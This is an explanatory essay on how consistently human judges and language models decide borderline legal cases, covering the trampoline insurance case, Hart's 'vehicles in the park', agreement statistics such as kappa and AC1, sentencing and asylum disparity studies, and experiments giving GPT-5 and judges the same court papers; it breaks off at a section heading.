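# Consistency and Appeal When AI Systems Apply Rules to Borderline Cases

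## Borderline cases, and how agreement about them is measured

Large language models (LLMs, or "models") are AI systems trained on text that produce text in answer to a prompt. Online platforms use them to judge whether a post breaks the rules, arbitration providers have begun to use them in disputes, and some American judges have asked them what a word in a contract means. Many such questions have an obvious answer. In a borderline case, competent people who know the rule and the facts still disagree about the verdict, meaning the outcome regardless of the reasons given for it. The person who loses a borderline case may naturally complain that another decider, or the same one on another day, would have decided differently, and that nobody will explain or review the decision.

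### The trampoline case

A good example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama. A family hired James Snell, a landscaper, for work that included pruning trees, laying sod and putting in sprinklers. They also wanted their trampoline at ground level, so Snell dug a pit, drained it, built retaining walls of concrete block, topped them with a decorative wooden cap and lowered the trampoline in. A few years later a father sued, alleging that his daughter had fallen off the trampoline and hit her face on the wooden cap.

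Snell's liability policy covered injuries that arose from "landscaping", a word the policy did not define. His insurer, United Specialty, refused to defend him, arguing that installing a trampoline is not landscaping. Snell sued, lost in the district court and appealed.

Dictionaries did not help much. One definition Snell offered covers any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land, which would include the pit and the walls, but Merriam-Webster's refers to altering the plant cover, which would exclude them. Judge Kevin Newsom, one of the three appeal judges, found that each simple test failed in some cases. Counting only natural improvements excludes garden paths, and requiring an aesthetic purpose excludes regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. When Newsom looked at photographs of the work, he felt that it was not landscaping but could not explain why.

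Newsom's clerk then asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which answered that installing an in-ground trampoline can be part of landscaping. Newsom also tried Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard answered yes under a broad definition and no under a narrow one, and said it was a matter of opinion, with no right or wrong answer.

The court never decided what "landscaping" means. Snell's insurance application had asked whether he did any construction of recreational or playground equipment, and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so Snell lost even if "landscaping" covered his work. Newsom joined that ruling and described the chatbots in a separate opinion. He proposed using them as one aid among several and rejected letting a model's answer settle a case.

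### Why rules leave borderline cases

The standard account of why this happens comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, and that around this core is a fringe, which he called the "penumbra", of cases that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. New inventions keep adding cases to the fringe.

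Logic cannot settle these cases. It can establish that if a toy car is a vehicle, the rule bars toy cars, but not whether a toy car is a vehicle, which is the only point in dispute. Hart argued that someone has to choose and take responsibility for the practical consequences. Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about a truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial. It is as much a truck as any other, yet few people would think the rule was meant for it. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller used this counterexample to insist that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. Hart and Fuller disagree about the core cases, but neither expects the words alone to decide borderline cases.

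According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), Newsom's experiment assumes that the word has one correct ordinary meaning and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Much of the criticism has focused on the second assumption, but Hart's argument casts doubt on the first. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, go further, arguing that applying a legal term is inherently a normative act, so the judge must still make a choice whatever the evidence about usage.

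Newsom's partial answer is that models train on a wide range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how most people use a word. A judge who believes that contracts should mean what ordinary readers take them to mean has good reason to want that prediction. Hart wrote of criminal statutes that taking the meaning that first occurs to an ordinary person can be a fair policy, but it is still a policy that somebody has adopted. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner said he wants a human to decide cases that could go either way, "so we can argue about it".

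Drafters can reduce the number of borderline cases by writing what lawyers call a rule, which fixes the outcome by a stated fact, instead of a standard, which requires the decider to weigh several considerations. "No vehicle heavier than 200 kilograms" is a rule, and "No vehicle that unreasonably disturbs other visitors" is a standard. The weight limit is easy to apply consistently, but it produces some results nobody wants, such as keeping out an ambulance. The standard lets the ambulance in, but two park keepers acting in good faith could disagree about an ice-cream van. The judges in Snell's case had both kinds of question before them and decided the case on the one answered by a tick box.

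### Five things that "consistency" can mean

People who call a decider consistent may have any of five properties in mind, and a decider can have one and lack the next.

*Repeat consistency*, the simplest kind, means that the same decider gives the same verdict each time it judges the identical case. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) calls a model with this property "stable". A model can be unstable even at settings meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. Newsom asked each chatbot the trampoline question once, and later suggested asking many times and recording the percentage of answers that agree.

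Consistency is harder to achieve when the facts and the rule stay fixed but the wording of the question changes. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this by giving 15 models 138 insurance scenarios like the trampoline one, each in nine wordings: "yes or no", "no or yes", a negated question, requests to agree or disagree with a statement, and lettered options in either order. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs of a scenario and a model, the model answered "covered" under some wordings and "not covered" under others.

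The figure somewhat overstates the models' inconsistency. Questions such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered confuse people too, and one wrong answer across the nine wordings is enough to prevent a unanimous verdict. But when the researchers set aside the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining five still produced a unanimous verdict for only a third of the items. A bigger reservation is that the rate describes an earlier generation of models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Most were small and none were recent. The exact rate does not affect the danger the researchers identified, which is that a party with an interest in the outcome can keep rephrasing the question until it gets the answer it wants.

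*Like-case consistency* concerns two cases that differ only in ways the rule treats as irrelevant. If Snell's trampoline work is landscaping in Fairhope, the same work should be landscaping for a customer in Mobile with another surname. To test this, someone must specify in advance which differences are irrelevant, and people often disagree about that in borderline cases. For example, they could disagree about whether a sunken hot tub is a like case, since it also needs a pit, a drain and a retaining wall.

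*Inter-rater reliability* is the extent to which different people, or different models, agree on the same cases. Low agreement can mean carelessness or a vague rule, but it can also mean that the rule supports two sensible readings. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam, in which three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers. Humans and models broadly agreed where the grading regulation prescribed how to mark. However, the regulation did not specify whether an answer without the decisive citation loses marks within its grade tier or belongs in a different tier. Two examiners read it one way and the third read it the other, and both readings were coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 fell in or near the majority's range, and only one came close to the third examiner's.

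That result weakens Newsom's proposed safeguard of asking several models and checking that their answers match. A person who consulted those 26 models would have found them nearly unanimous on a question that divided three trained examiners. Picking the model that agrees best with a human panel would not help either, because that procedure selects for the majority's reading.

The last property is consistency across versions, which is whether a system's answers stay the same when a company updates or replaces it. An individual human judge has no close counterpart to this kind of change, because a person's views drift gradually. Google, for example, had already replaced Bard with Gemini by the time the Eleventh Circuit published its opinion.

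### A decider can be consistent and wrong

A decision-maker can have all of these properties and still be wrong. Suppose a claims handler believes that landscaping means only plants, and refuses every claim that involves a wall, a path or a drain. The handler will give the same verdict every time, however the customer phrases the claim, and will treat like cases alike. If the policy does cover walls, paths and drains, all of those refusals are wrong. Hart described a similar judge, who picks three features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and requires all three in every case. Applying the park rule, this judge would bar an electric toy car and allow bicycles. Hart thought decisions made this blindly hardly deserved to be called decisions.

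Purushothama and colleagues found that, when asked the plain yes-or-no question, two of their 15 models answered "covered" in all 138 scenarios and a third answered "not covered" in all 138. They compared these models to stopped clocks. Human respondents, about 30 per scenario, had favored coverage in 84 scenarios and opposed it in 54, so a model that always answers "covered" matches the human majority 61 percent of the time, even though its answer never varies with the facts. One of the two models that always answered "covered" was consistent across scenarios but not across wordings. Its verdicts across the nine wordings split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios.

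A more capable model can be confidently wrong about a single case. In one scenario, a sculptor filled an upstairs bathtub with paint, which leaked through a crack and ruined the floor and walls. The insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, while 17 percent of the human respondents thought the damage was covered.

Statisticians make the same distinction between reliability, which is how closely repeated or parallel judgments agree, and validity, which is how closely they match an outside criterion. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, observe that validity is often hard to assess because there is no reference standard. Borderline cases lack one almost by definition. The insurance study used a head count of laypeople as its criterion, which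 suits a court that looks for ordinary meaning but not one that looks for the purpose of the policy. Researchers therefore tend to measure agreement, which they can do without an outside criterion.

### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Suppose two moderators independently decide whether to keep or remove each of the same 1,000 posts. They both keep 830 and both remove 30. They disagree on the other 140, with each moderator removing 70 posts that the other keeps.

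Raw agreement is the share of posts on which the verdicts match, which here is (830 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.86. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends it as a baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Each moderator here keeps 900 of the 1,000 posts, and two people who each kept 90% of posts at random would also agree most of the time.

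Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with a formula of the same shape:

coefficient = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is raw agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than expected by chance. The two measures differ only in E. Honda and Ohyama (2020) set out this difference for two raters and two possible verdicts in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

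For kappa, E is the agreement that would result if each moderator kept their usual share of posts but handed out the verdicts at random. If the first keeps a share p and the second a share r,

E = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

In the example, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

The statistician behind AC1, Kilem Gwet, started from a different idea, that agreement counts as chance only when at least one rater is guessing. A guess between two verdicts produces a match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximated it by 4q(1 − q), where q is the average share of posts kept. That quantity equals 1 when the verdicts divide evenly and shrinks toward 0 as one verdict takes over. Half of it gives

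E = 2 × q × (1 − q)

Here that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.86 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.83.

The same 1,000 pairs of verdicts therefore give a kappa of 0.22 and an AC1 of 0.83, and both are calculated correctly. They differ in how they account for most posts getting the same verdict. In kappa, this is taken to mean that the moderators would often agree by chance, whereas in AC1 it is taken to mean that they were seldom guessing. Changing the counts shows how each measure behaves.

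| Situation | Both keep | Both remove | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 830 | 30 | 140 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Verdicts evenly divided | 430 | 430 | 140 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both keep 90 percent at random | 810 | 10 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| One moderator keeps everything | 950 | 0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| The example plus 9,000 harmless posts | 9,830 | 30 | 140 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

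The two measures give the same value when the verdicts divide evenly, but problems arise when one verdict is much more common. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) discusses the "paradox" that kappa can be low while raw agreement is high. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of public comments about harm from AI, reports real data that resemble the fourth row. Two annotators checked samples at each stage of the study, and kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator chose the dominant answer every time, although raw agreement and AC1 stayed high.

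In the third row, AC1 is 0.78 even though the moderators have not read the posts, so it is not simply a corrected version of kappa. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, note more generally that AC1 can be positive when raters draw their verdicts independently from the same skewed distribution. They regard the two coefficients as measuring different things, and advise researchers to name their main measure beforehand instead of picking whichever gives the most favorable result.

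The last row matters most for borderline cases. Adding 9,000 posts that no one would remove raises raw agreement and AC1 to 0.99, but the moderators still disagree just as much about the difficult posts. In both the first row and the last, when one moderator removes a post, the other also removes it only 30 percent of the time. This simpler figure captures the disagreement, and someone whose post was just removed would probably rather know it than any of the coefficients.

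Verbal labels add to the confusion. On a widely used scale, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", so a careless reader could apply both labels to the example. Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports both measures for four pairs of clinicians who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder. Kappa for the pairs was 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and AC1 was 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000, so the third pair agreed better than the second by kappa but worse by AC1.

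A kappa from one study therefore cannot be compared directly with an AC1 from another. Deciders who score 0.83 on one measure are not necessarily more consistent than deciders who score 0.22 on the other. Even two kappas are only roughly comparable, because each depends on how common the rarer verdict was in its sample.

### The least that an appeal needs

Even when agreement is high, some people will lose borderline cases that another decider would have let them win. Their remedy is an appeal. A decision is appealable if the person can find out why they lost, contest the decision, and have it decided again. This requires at least a stated reason, a record of the information the decider had, and a reviewer who has that record and can change the result. The law may require more, depending on what the person stands to lose.

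A full statement of reasons gives the rule, the facts and how the rule applies to the facts. United's letter to Snell had all three. United quoted the clause that limited coverage to landscaping, cited the allegation about assembling and installing a trampoline, and concluded that the injury did not arise from landscaping. Snell complained that the reasoning was thin because United never explained what it took landscaping to be. Still, he could tell from the letter that he needed to contest the meaning of "landscaping", which he could not have learned from a bare "claim denied" or "post removed".

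The record included the policy, the application, the injured girl's complaint and the photographs of the pit. When a decision involves a model, the record also has to include the exact prompt, the answer and the version of the system. Newsom printed the questions and answers in an appendix and recommended that others do the same. The appendix preserves Bard's answers, but Bard is no longer available, so nobody can ask it the question again in different words.

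The Eleventh Circuit reviewed the district court's ruling *de novo*, applying the same legal test afresh without deferring to the lower court's conclusion. The three judges affirmed because of the box Snell had ticked on his application, a ground that United had not specifically relied on in its letter.

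## Criminal sentencing: how far judges differ on the same file

James Snell could take his dispute to three appeal judges who did not have to defer to the district court's reading of his policy. Until the late 1980s, a person sentenced in an American federal court had no comparable remedy. Congress set a maximum sentence for each crime, often a high one. The trial judge could choose any sentence up to that maximum, and appeal courts rarely changed it. The sentence therefore depended heavily on which judge a defendant got, and in 1974 the judges of one region ran an experiment on themselves to measure how much.

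### The Second Circuit experiment

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports how 50 trial judges in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, sentenced defendants from identical papers. The group included all 43 of the circuit's trial judges in active service. Over six weeks, each judge received up to 30 presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the defendant's history. The first 20 came from real cases, with names, dates and places changed. The organizers had asked probation offices for cases that would not strike a judge as unusual, and no judge received the file of a defendant they had sentenced in the real case.

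Three of the 20 files show the range of the results.

| File | Lightest sentence | Median | Heaviest sentence | Sentences counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union official, convicted at trial of extortionate lending and tax offenses | 3 years in prison | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 20 years and a $65,000 fine | 45 |
| Man in his early twenties who pleaded guilty to bank robbery | 5 years in prison | 10 years | 18 years and a $5,000 fine | 48 |
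| Woman with a long heroin addiction and over 20 convictions, who pleaded guilty to possession | 1 year of probation | 1 year in prison | 2 years in prison | 39 |

These ranges reflect disagreement among many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In the bank robbery case, 12 judges chose 15 years or more, 16 chose ten years and seven chose five. In the heroin case, ten judges imposed the maximum of two years in prison, five imposed only probation, and eight others declined to sentence the woman without further information. In 16 of the 20 files, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison, and in 12 of those they still disagreed after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five most lenient sentences.

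Parole reduced the differences somewhat. The union official would have become eligible for release after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest. But parole did not reduce the difference between a defendant who went to prison and one who did not.

The sentences in the experiment were hypothetical, so the judges may have taken less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge accepted that this could have exaggerated the disagreement. They looked at eight files involving offenses that nearly every judge would have known well, and counted only the 32 judges with more than five years on the bench. The spread hardly changed. That makes unfamiliarity an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how the same judges would have sentenced a real defendant. The design also reduced disagreement in one way, because every judge read the same report, whereas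 in practice two probation officers might describe similar defendants quite differently.

Partridge and Eldridge found that only two of the 50 judges were consistently severe and only one was consistently lenient, although lawyers often explain disparity by dividing judges into the harsh and the soft. They took 13 files that nearly all the judges had sentenced and ranked the judges by severity on each. Most had an average rank close to the middle, but of the 29 nearest the middle, 26 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one file and one of the ten most lenient in another.

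Partridge and Eldridge pointed out that each judge might still have had a rational and consistent approach that differed from those of other judges. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that individual judges were inconsistent. Each judge sentenced each file only once, so the experiment measured agreement between judges and could not measure whether a judge would give the same file the same sentence again. A judge who was harsh on the robber and lenient with the forger may have had a considered view of how severely to punish each crime, or may have been in a bad mood when reading the robber's file.

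### Asylum claims and the luck of the draw

An experiment on paper does not show whether real litigants face the same differences. The most direct way to find out is to study a court that assigns cases without regard to their merits. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) did this for American asylum claims, in which a person seeks protection from persecution at home. Its immigration court data covered January 2000 to August 2004. Within each court, administrators assigned new cases to even out the workload, with some exceptions. Returning cases, for example, generally went back to the judge who had heard them before.

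In Miami, one judge granted 5 percent of Colombian asylum claims and another granted 88 percent. In New York, two judges who worked in the same suite of offices had the lowest and highest grant rates for Albanian claims, 5 and 96 percent. The comparison included only judges who had decided at least 50 claims from the country in question. With 50 cases and a true grant rate of 30 percent, the Miami average for Colombians, a judge's observed rate would usually fall between 17 and 43 percent, so luck alone can't explain rates of 5 and 88 percent.

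When cases are assigned at random, two judges in the same court should, over enough cases, see about the same mix of strong and weak claims, honest and dishonest applicants, and good and bad lawyers. A gap between their grant rates then can't be explained by one judge receiving weaker cases. If the two Miami judges saw the same mix, at least 83 of every 100 Colombian claims would have ended differently before the other judge. The real figure could be higher, because the calculation uses only the difference between the two grant rates, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Two judges who each grant half of their claims could disagree about every claim. Similarly, Second Circuit judges whose average sentences were near the middle still disagreed about individual defendants.

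Differences between courts do not support the same inference, because applicants were not randomly assigned to cities. Chinese asylum applicants won 7 percent of their claims in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando, but the two groups may have had different claims. Comparing applicants with and without lawyers raises a similar problem. Those with a lawyer won 45.6 percent of the time and those without one 16.3 percent, but lawyers can turn down hopeless cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues acknowledged this but doubted that it explained the whole difference.

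Grant rates also cannot show which judge is right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues noted that a judge far from the average might be the fairest, if the others refuse too many claims. They therefore recommended better training and a stronger, more independent appeal body rather than quotas. The law professor Stephen Legomsky worried that politicians would instead rein in or fire the outliers. In an article described in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, he warned that this would badly damage the independence of the remaining judges.

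### Comparing judges with themselves

Neither study shows whether one judge treats two similar people alike. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, tried to measure this in misdemeanor bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. A magistrate there decides whether to release an arrested person on a personal bond, a promise to return to court, or to require a secured bond, which costs money up front. The data covered 22,361 cases and 21 magistrates.

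No two of these cases were identical, so the researchers matched similar ones. They measured similarity using recorded features such as the type of offense, the defendant's age and the county's rules on who must have a hearing, and gave more weight to the more important features. They took a case decided by one magistrate and found two close matches, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a colleague. They repeated this about a thousand times for each pair of magistrates. Most magistrates decided their own matched cases the same way 60 to 80 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed in only about 50 to 60 percent of matched cases.

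The figure of up to 40 percent does not show how often a magistrate contradicts herself, because the records named the offense but not how serious it was. The paper reproduces notes from two hearings on misdemeanor family assault. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and another had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their small child. The magistrate released the first on a personal bond and refused one to the second. The two cases look much alike in the records, so these decisions could count as inconsistent, though most people would call them good judgment.

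Imperfect matching can therefore explain some, and perhaps most, of the disagreement within a magistrate's own cases. It is less able to explain why magistrates agreed with themselves more than with one another, since missing information about severity should lower both rates of agreement. But two other features of the study could have widened that gap. Magistrates received somewhat different mixes of cases, so a colleague's nearest case may have been a poorer match. Before matching, the researchers also removed the roughly 18 percent of cases that no simple model of the magistrate's own decisions could predict. They had good reason to, since all 100 removed cases they checked by hand involved errors or missing information. But removing cases in which magistrates departed from their usual pattern tends to make them look more consistent with themselves.

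Manchanda and colleagues treated 50 percent as the level of random guessing, but the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of the cases. Two cases drawn at random from these would have the same outcome about 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71). If 71 percent is the right baseline, many magistrates were no more consistent than chance, and pairs of magistrates agreed less often on similar cases than on unrelated ones, which is hard to believe. The researchers may have balanced the two outcomes when they drew their samples, which would make 50 percent the right baseline, but they do not report doing so.

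The same study also tested consistency without relying on matching. The researchers built short decision trees, or chains of yes-or-no questions, to predict each magistrate's rulings. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the trees reproduced at least 85 percent of decisions once the unpredictable cases were removed. Trees fitted to one magistrate usually did much worse on another's cases. For example, the trees for the magistrate labeled Judge 16 were wrong about 6 percent of the time on that magistrate's own cases, but far more often on those of Judges 1 and 8. This supports the more charitable reading of the Second Circuit results, that each judge follows a fairly stable policy but the policies differ.

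### Models and the average judge

A language model is an attractive source of uniform sentences because one model could handle cases that would otherwise go to many judges with different policies. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (*Justice Quarterly*, 2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: with the task alone, with worked examples, and with a request to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

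The models' answers varied less than the judges' partly because of what the researchers compared. The 123 judges each formed a separate opinion, while repeated answers from one model are more like one judge sentencing the same defendant repeatedly. Three models from three companies provide at most three separate opinions.

From the second finding, the researchers argued that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges, which is their larger claim. They granted that nobody knows the correct sentence, and used the judges' average as a deliberately modest benchmark. They reasoned that a model that outperforms the judges even on this measure is closer to any plausible correct answer.

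Whatever the right sentence is, the average of several judges' sentences is never farther from it than the individual sentences are on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, for an average of 6, and the right sentence is 4. The judges miss it by 2.8 years on average, while a program that always gives 6 years misses it by 2.

But the argument holds only if the model gives the average itself, and a model can pass the test just by coming closer to the average than the judges do. The five judges' sentences differ from their 6-year average by a mean of 2.4 years, so a program that always prints "8" also passes, because it is only 2 years off. If the right sentence is 4 years, this program misses by 4 and does worse than the typical judge. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that the judges share. If all five are too lenient and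 the right sentence is 12 years, the judges miss by 6 years on average, and so does a program that prints "6".

Neither program has read the file. A system can score well on this measure by predicting the average sentence for an offense and ignoring the defendant. The comparison covers only two cases, so it can hardly show whether a model would respond to the differences between one rape case and another. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study, partly fills this gap by using real cases, and found a strong correlation between models' sentences and those the courts had imposed. The correlation shows that the models distinguish serious cases from minor ones, but it would be just as strong if a model added five years to every sentence. A model can also score higher by reproducing any bias the courts have. Experiments that separately vary the law and how sympathetic the parties are can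 better show what a model responds to.

A sentence close to the average still has some value for a defendant who fears getting 20 years when most judges would have given ten. Using a machine is one way to bring sentences closer to the average, and the federal courts had tried several others first.

### Sentencing guidelines

Neither experience nor discussion appeared to make the Second Circuit judges' sentences more alike. Long-serving judges disagreed about as much as recent appointees. Judges in Brooklyn's federal district had for years discussed each sentence with two colleagues before imposing it. When ten of them sentenced the bank robber separately for the experiment, their sentences ranged from 5 to 15 years. Partridge and Eldridge acknowledged that the discussions may have moderated actual sentences, but saw little sign that they had created a common approach.

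Congress chose a stronger remedy in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created a commission to write guidelines. These took effect in 1987 and essentially replaced a standard with something close to a rule. A judge using them works out an offense level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from 1 to 6. The offense level starts from a base for the crime and rises or falls with facts such as the use of a weapon or the amount stolen. A grid then gives a range of months for each combination of level and category. The top of the range may exceed the bottom by no more than a quarter or six months, whichever is greater. In the 2023 manual, a bank robbery without a weapon or other aggravating facts is level 22, for which a first offender faces 41 to 51 months before any reduction for pleading guilty.

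The guidelines did narrow the differences. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite an estimate by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith that the average sentences of two federal judges differed by about 17 percent, or five months, just before the guidelines. The same three researchers put the difference at about 11 percent, or four months, in the years that followed. These figures are much smaller than a range of 3 to 20 years because they compare each judge's average over many cases, where harsh and lenient sentences offset each other. They therefore probably understate both the original disagreement and any effect the guidelines had on it. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court records, has warned more generally that measures of sentencing disparity depend heavily on the method and assumptions used.

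Critics objected that the grid treated different people alike. The commission declared a defendant's education, work record and family ties "not ordinarily relevant", although a judge deciding whether prison will do more harm than good might want to know all three. Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes became leading critics of the system, which in their view replaced judgment with calculation. Others complained that discretion had merely moved from judges to prosecutors, whose choice of charge now largely determined the sentencing range.

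Complaints that sentences are not tailored to the individual predate the sentencing guidelines. Campbell (1974) describes *United States v. Stewart Foss*, in which two men who had each received three years for distributing cocaine argued on appeal that the trial court had failed to "individualize" their sentences. Harris County's old bail system shows the harm that uniformity can do. A written schedule started bail at $500 for a misdemeanor and raised it in $500 steps based on the charge and the defendant's record. Magistrates followed the schedule in the vast majority of hearings, which typically lasted a minute or two. Two people with the same charge and record could expect the same bail, and the one who could not pay it stayed in jail. A lawsuit over that system led to a settlement that gave discretion to the magistrates Manchanda and colleagues studied.

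Defenders of guidelines can answer with the bank robber case. All 48 judges read about the same man, with the same upbringing, record and crime, so nothing about him can explain why some gave him 5 years and others 15 or more. Discretion lets a judge respond to relevant differences between offenders, but it also adds variation in sentences that has nothing to do with the offender, and a defendant can't tell which of the two produced his sentence. On this view, a commission that leaves out something important can publicly correct the omission for everyone at once, which isn't possible when 50 judges each follow a private policy.

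This reply is stronger against unguided discretion than against a system that lets judges depart from the range for good reason. The guidelines always permitted some departures. In 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. A federal judge must still calculate the range but may sentence outside it after explaining why, and an appeal court can review both the calculation and the explanation.

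## Judges and models given the same court papers

Researchers can test what a judge responds to by changing a single feature of a case and seeing whether the verdict changes. Two teams did this with American federal judges, and Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, later gave the same court papers to language models.

The experiments bear on an old disagreement about judging. Formalists hold that a judge should apply the rules and precedents to the facts, whatever the judge thinks of the result. The legal realists of the early twentieth century replied that, in practice, policy, morality and personal reactions also shape judges' rulings. Some realists think this is often good.

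### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges an invented but ordinary dispute. Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. The first judge on the case sets her damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000, then steps down because of ill health. Nebraska law allows her the full amount, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The replacement judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

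Each judge had 50 minutes with the first judge's findings, a memorandum from each side and the full text of every authority cited. Klerman and Spamann varied three features of the case, which made eight versions (2 × 2 × 2):

- The court sat in Wyoming or in South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident.
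- The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The place of the accident and the shared home state therefore always gave opposite answers.
- Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic person. One might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, for example, which neither state's doctrine makes relevant.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, the same documents, word for word. They ran each version 25 times, for a total of 200 runs. Sympathy never changes the correct answer, so each row below combines two versions.

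| Court | Accident | Shared home | Correct answer by design | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, $250,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, $750,000 | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, $750,000 | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, $250,000 | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

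GPT-5 was correct in 100 percent of runs and the judges in 52 percent. Whether the sympathetic party was the defendant or the plaintiff had no detectable effect on GPT-5 or the judges. The judges applied the cap in 10 of 30 cases with a sympathetic defendant and in 9 of 31 with a sympathetic plaintiff.

The judges scored about as well as they would have by ignoring the law. When the correct answer was Nebraska, 23 of 33 judges chose Nebraska, and when it was Kansas, 19 of 28 still chose Nebraska. Parker therefore received full damages about 70 percent of the time either way. The Wyoming judges do seem to have responded to their rule, but there were only 13 of them. Klerman and Spamann concluded that they had "at best weak evidence" that the law influenced the judges, or that rules constrain judges more than standards do. Their earlier working paper, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (2021),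 had reported "stronger evidence" for the second claim.

The 52 percent figure also depends on how many judges received each version. Almost four in five received a version with the South Dakota standard, under which compliance was lower. Posner and Saran's regression, which in effect gives the eight versions equal weight, gives a figure of 61 percent for the judges. The judges also worked without the clerks, colleagues and extra time they would have had in a real case.

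Posner and Saran accept that 200 runs of one model are not equivalent to 200 judges. The runs do show that GPT-5 had repeat consistency on these court papers. They also show like-case consistency, since changing which party was sympathetic made no difference.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also gave the correct answer every time. Older models varied much more, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92 percent, GPT-4o at 90, o4-mini at 79, Llama 4 Maverick at 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 at 50. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state in every run, which was right in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming.

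Posner and Saran also checked whether the result depended on the prompt. They told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment, and that the court, the place of the accident and the parties' characters were deliberate choices. The model was again correct every time. It could not identify the study that the papers came from, and more than once credited them to the law professor Cass Sunstein, so it was probably not repeating answers from its training data. One alternative prompt is a weaker test than the nine wordings that Purushothama and colleagues used for their insurance questions.

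### A war crimes appeal

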